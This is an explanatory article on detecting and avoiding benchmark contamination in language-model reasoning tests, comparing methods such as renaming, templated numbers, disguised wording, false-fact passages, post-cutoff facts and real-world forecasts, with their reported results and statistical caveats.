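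| Completion | No exact match, except perhaps for the names of the clubs |
| Name cloze | A false alarm, because the model supplies "Messi" |
| Accuracy after the cutoff | No fall, if new questions are about equally well-known careers |

Even if a search finds no copies of the question, the model may still know about Messi's career. The false alarms occur when a detection method picks up this knowledge and the result is wrongly taken as evidence of a leaked question. Deleting every copy of the question would not remove the knowledge. The developer would also have to delete or mask the newspaper reports and encyclopaedia articles about Messi's career.

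## Rewriting whole questions or making new ones

Test-makers cannot delete the newspaper reports about Messi from a model's training data, but they can change a question so that those reports no longer give the answer. Removing the names is one mild way to do this. Researchers have also replaced numbers, disguised the wording, put false facts in the passage, and asked about events that had not happened yet. The table applies each change to the Messi question.

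| Change | The question afterwards | Does remembering the old answer help? | Does knowing Messi's career help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name removal | Player A leaves Club D for Club B | Sometimes | Only if the model recognises him |
| Template | Software fills in other names, clubs and dates | Rarely | No |
| Disguised wording | Made-up words replace the names and key terms | Less often | Only if the model sees through the disguise |
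| False facts | The passage sends Messi to Inter Miami in 2021 | No, it misleads | No, it misleads |
| Invented people | The passage follows a player who never existed | No | No |
| New facts | The question covers a move after the knowledge cutoff | No | It may mislead |
| Forecast | Who will win Inter Miami's next match? | No answer exists yet | Yes, and fairly |

### New names and numbers from a template

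The school maths problems in GSM8K mention many people, but nobody famous. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates. Each template keeps the steps of the solution, leaves blanks for names and numbers, and sets conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. Software filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 problems. A memorised answer is of little use because new numbers usually change the answer. The drawbacks are that people have to write and check the templates, and that new numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

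The table shows accuracy for five of the 25 models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier. The last column comes from a separate experiment with irrelevant clauses.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
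| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed only the names or only the numbers, and published these results as charts. With new names, most models scored close to their original accuracy, though scores varied between sets of names. With new numbers, accuracy was lower and varied more. Changing both lowered accuracy further.

The small effect of names is unsurprising, because a problem about Oliver's kiwis supplies all the numbers, and no model has learned anything about this Oliver. Changing the names could therefore disrupt only a model's memory of the problem itself, and some of that memory can remain, as it did in Bisharat and colleagues' experiment with TLA+.

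The fall in scores with new numbers seems to be better evidence of memorisation, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesise that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning. However, their significance test treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, when it is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 3.4 points for a model at 87%. They concede that their results are not significant under a test proposed by other researchers, which treats both scores as estimates.

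Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models and allowed for some templates being harder than others. They fitted

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u<sub>t</sub>*,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and *u<sub>t</sub>* captures the difficulty of template *t*. The term *b* shows whether the new versions changed accuracy. It differed reliably from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. A fall that is not significant can still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one. But the 20 results are also not 20 independent pieces of evidence, because every model answered the same originals.

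The new problems also contained larger numbers. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each problem:

*γ* = Σ log<sub>10</sub> *n*.

A problem with the numbers 44 and 58 has a *γ* of 3.41, and changing them to 144 and 158 raises it to 4.36. After Długosz and colleagues controlled for *γ*, the new versions no longer had a significant effect on four of the eight models. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. Learned patterns remained the best explanation they found for only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. They changed names and numbers together, so their results do not revise the separate finding about names.

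### Irrelevant clauses and the re-test

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not change the correct answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a small Llama model both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such mistakes as a sign that models turn statements into calculations without understanding them.

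Other researchers re-tested this claim in March 2026. The original problems with added clauses were not public, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. In one rejected clause, officials later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers, which would change the total.

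On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 problems that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance. The models had mostly been reacting to clauses that a sensible reader might also take into account. At least one published example from 2024 seems to have the same problem. It asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether to leave out the donated ones.

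The re-test's filter may have removed difficult clauses along with faulty ones. It kept 12% of the clauses with the first judge and 36% with a second model as judge, but the falls were indistinguishable from zero with either. The re-test covered only the added clauses and did not compare original names with new ones, so it neither supports nor weakens the finding that new names had little effect.

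### Disguising the words

Replacing letters or key terms hides more than replacing names, but it can easily break the question. This is why Khouja and colleagues needed experts to disguise their Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" changes its vowel to suit the vowel before it, as in "evsiz" (homeless) and "tuzsuz" (without salt). Swapping e with o and i with u gives "ovsuz" and "tizsiz", and a solver can still work out the rule. Swapping vowels at random would break up the pairs the rule depends on and might make the puzzle unsolvable.

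The disguise lowered scores for people as well as models, but a further check suggests that it keeps models from using prior knowledge. Khouja and colleagues removed information from the puzzles so that reasoning alone could not solve them. GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the undisguised puzzles but only 0.02 on the disguised ones. In one case it had simply translated an English sentence into Welsh.

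The disguise left the names of people, gods and sacred places unchanged. A distinctive name could therefore still reveal a puzzle's language, but that would help only a little when all the other words have unfamiliar spellings. The test does not show how much names contribute, because it changes almost everything except the names.

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, disguised puzzles with ordinary words. Their benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, includes two famous logic puzzles whose clues, such as "the dog-owner drinks coffee", determine where each item goes in a five-by-five grid. Both puzzles and their solutions are widely available online. Beyer and Reed replaced some or all of the items, for instance turning drinks into hobbies, but kept the logic of the clues. On one puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in nearly the whole grid correctly with the original items.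 With all the items replaced, they did about as well as random placement, which gets one cell in five right.

When only some rows had new items, all of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were in those rows. The logic was the same in every row, so the model had probably memorised part of the grid. The new items were familiar words, so strange wording is unlikely to have caused the drop in performance. However, the evidence comes from a few versions each of two puzzles, and the models tested are no longer current.

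*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah et al., 2026) found smaller losses in newer models. Disguising logic questions lowered performance by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini. Some of the disguised questions changed the directions or the frame of reference in a navigation problem, which may add work as well as hide familiar wording.

*MMLU-SR* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) took questions from the academic test MMLU and replaced key terms with unrelated words plus definitions. For example, "Enzyme assay" became "Hat", defined as any laboratory technique that measures enzyme activity. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 79.2% with new terms in the questions, to 75.7% with new terms in the answers, and to 69.5% with both.

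Wang and colleagues attribute the falls to poor comprehension, but some of the definitions carried less information than the names they replaced. The definition of one answer option, the genetic disorder Tay-Sachs disease, mentioned the progressive destruction of nerve cells, and ChatGPT took it for Huntington's disease. A doctor could make the same mistake, because the definition fits both.

Some of the new questions were probably faulty as well. GPT-4o's score on moral scenarios fell from 81.3% to 14.3% when only the answers changed. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a model that merely failed to understand the new terms should have scored higher. This subject accounts for about 5 of the 12 points GPT-4o lost across the 13 humanities subjects.

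### Giving the passage a false answer

A model that answers from memory will be wrong if the passage contradicts that memory, as in the altered Messi passage. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of change for questions about long texts.

Their software first looks for signs that a model is using memory. It asks the question without the text, rewords it, and asks a contradictory version to see whether the old answer comes back. If any of these checks suggests memory, a model finds the passages that support the answer and writes several versions with a different one. In the published illustration, Dubai becomes Mars. The software then chooses the version *C* with the highest value of

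PPL(*q*) − PPL(*q* | *C*),

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, and *q* is the question. Fang and colleagues interpret a high value as a strong contradiction of the model's knowledge. But the formula measures how much the passage helps to predict the question, so it may mainly favour passages that stay close to the topic.

The table shows how often models gave exactly the expected answer on three of the four question sets.

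| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% → 55% | 69% → 45% | 51% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% → 53% | 72% → 42% | 57% → 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% → 53% | 64% → 41% | 35% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 45% | 60% → 41% | 23% → 33% |

GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions without being given any text, so memory could have raised its original score. This no-data baseline does not separate leaked questions from knowledge about the entities, and Fang and colleagues call both "leakage".

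Losing the help of memory cannot explain Qwen2.5-7B's 10-point rise on MuSiQue. The rewritten passages may have stated the answer more plainly than the originals. Rewriting can also make a question harder if another part of a long text still contains the true fact, because the two passages then conflict and a careful reader may be unsure which to follow. These side effects make it hard to say how much of the falls in score came from losing the help of memory.

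A milder version picked the new answer at random instead of choosing the one that conflicted most strongly. GPT-4o scored 69% on the original HotpotQA, 49% with random answers and 45% with the main method. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the answer rather than from choosing the most conflicting one.

### Invented documents and recent facts

An invented document avoids the conflict because the model has no facts about it to remember. RepLiQA, a question set from 2024, uses documents that people wrote about imaginary events, people and places. The names can stay in the text because entity knowledge cannot supply the answers. But a model may still find an answer by matching words, and the documents can enter the training data of later models. Realistic documents are also expensive to write by hand. Software can generate them far more cheaply, as Gu and colleagues did with their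 renamed worlds and Fatemi and colleagues with their synthetic timelines.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, kept real people and used facts that changed after a model's knowledge cutoff. Their main example is Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. The software takes the following steps:

1. It searches the database Wikidata for facts with start and end dates, such as a player's membership of a team.
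2. It selects those that changed after the cutoff.
3. It finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that its summary mentions both the player and the new team.
4. It writes a question from a template and supplies the article as the passage.

It can also link several facts into one question, such as who coaches the team that Messi plays for. Nobody has to write questions by hand. Human checkers found that about 97% of the answers to the simpler questions were correct.

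The multiple-choice version includes the outdated answer as an option, so choosing it can show that a model relied on old knowledge. As the facts became more recent, Mistral Nemo chose the correct option less often (down from 91.0% to 85.5%) and the outdated one more often (up from 6.4% to 13.3%), so its knowledge of the entities had become a disadvantage. Accuracy fell for most models after their cutoffs, which Wu and colleagues attribute to contamination in the older questions. But training on ordinary articles about the players would also help with the older questions, even if the questions had never leaked.

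They describe the benchmark as strictly free of contamination, which is a little too strong. Clubs often announce a transfer weeks before it takes effect, so a model could have learned about the transfer before its official start date. The protection also ends once models are trained on later data, so testing newer models requires newer questions.

### Forecasts with real names

The answer to a question about a future event cannot leak, because it does not exist yet. During the 2026 football World Cup, *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six leading models to predict all 104 matches before kickoff. The models saw the real names of teams and players and could search the web.

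Real names are harmless here because neither the training data nor the web contained the score. The name "Argentina" gives a model information about the team's strength, which a human forecaster would also have, but not the result. Replacing it with "Team A" would remove information useful for a good forecast without preventing a leak. In a test on past matches, however, the same name could let a model recall or look up the result.

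The timing needs some care. The researchers used three safeguards:

- The background file on each team contained results only from matches already played.
- Every prediction had to arrive before kickoff, since a later web search could have found the score.
- They fixed the wording, the betting line and the scoring rules before asking any model about a match.

On average, the models correctly predicted the outcome (win, draw or loss) of 63.9% of matches. Always choosing the bookmaker's favourite would have scored 64.4%, and random guessing 33.3%. With 104 matches, the standard error of such a score is nearly 5 points, so the models and the bookmaker did about equally well. The models chose the favourite in 85.6 to 90.4% of matches.

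A test without leaked results can still have a shortcut. Each prompt included a bookmaker's line, and a model could match the average score of the six models by always picking the favourite. The score does not show whether the models analysed injuries and recent form or just followed the odds. A version without the line would be a useful comparison, though a model with web access could look up the odds.

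Forecasts also take time and depend heavily on luck. Accuracy was 86.5% in the round of 32 but 8.3% in the semi-finals, where six models predicted two matches and only one of the twelve predictions was right. The benchmark can't be reused in this form, because the results are now public and future models will learn them in training.

Wang and colleagues had also built SocietyBench, a benchmark that hides the names and dates of real past events. They suggest that if models perform similarly on past events with hidden names and future events with real names, then hiding the names did no harm. But similar scores could be a coincidence, because SocietyBench covers 25 social events and the other benchmark covers a single football tournament. A closer comparison would use the same kind of question for both, asking one model before the event and giving a later model a version with the names hidden.

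### What a reasoning score has to measure

Khouja and colleagues propose that a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning is both necessary and sufficient for success. Reasoning is unnecessary if a model can succeed through memory or matching, and insufficient if a model can reason soundly and still fail, for instance because a definition fits two diseases. Few tests fully meet this condition, but it helps explain why removing a shortcut can improve a test in one way and damage it in another.

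Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share *r* of the questions. Let *s* be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct mark, and *g* the chance of a correct mark without it. The expected score is then

*A* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*g*.

Reasoning is sufficient if *s* is 1, and necessary if *g* is 0 (or, in a multiple-choice test, no higher than chance). The figures below are invented and describe a model that reasons soundly on half of the questions.

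| Version | *s* | *g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With names | 0.98 | 0.60 | 79.0% |
| Without names | 0.90 | 0.25 | 57.5% |

The model reasons soundly on 50% of questions in both rows, and neither score equals 50%. But the second version's score rises more when the model's reasoning improves. If *r* rises by 10 points, the score rises by 10(*s* − *g*) points, which is 3.8 with names and 6.5 without. A rewrite that lowered *s* to 0.50 and *g* to 0.25 would be worse than the original, since the same improvement would add only 2.5 points.

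Researchers can roughly estimate *g* with a no-data baseline, though this misses matching cues in the passage. They can roughly estimate *s* by testing careful human solvers, or models given exactly the relevant evidence. Zhang and Li's evidence-grounded accuracy instead credits a correct answer only if it also responds to changes in the data.

People also disagree about what counts as reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, which rules out repeating a memorised solution. Bean and colleagues also exclude memorised answers. Długosz and colleagues would also exclude arithmetic, so a model that used the right method but multiplied incorrectly would not have failed at reasoning. That distinction makes sense for research on how models solve problems. It matters less for the kind of use Kearns has in mind, such as preparing a tax return,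 because a mistake in either reasoning or arithmetic would make the return wrong.

The same issue arises when a question requires background knowledge. A medical exam is supposed to test whether a candidate knows what Tay-Sachs disease is, so replacing the term with a definition changes the skill being tested. Forecasting a football match requires knowledge of the teams but not of the score.

A test-maker can ask whether the people who rely on the score would want the model to use a given piece of knowledge. An investor would want an analyst to use knowledge of what a company sells when judging its new results. But in a test on old earnings calls, the company's name may also help a model recall what the share price did next, which no analyst could have known at the time. Masking the name removes both kinds of knowledge, while asking about next quarter's results removes only the knowledge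 of what happened later.
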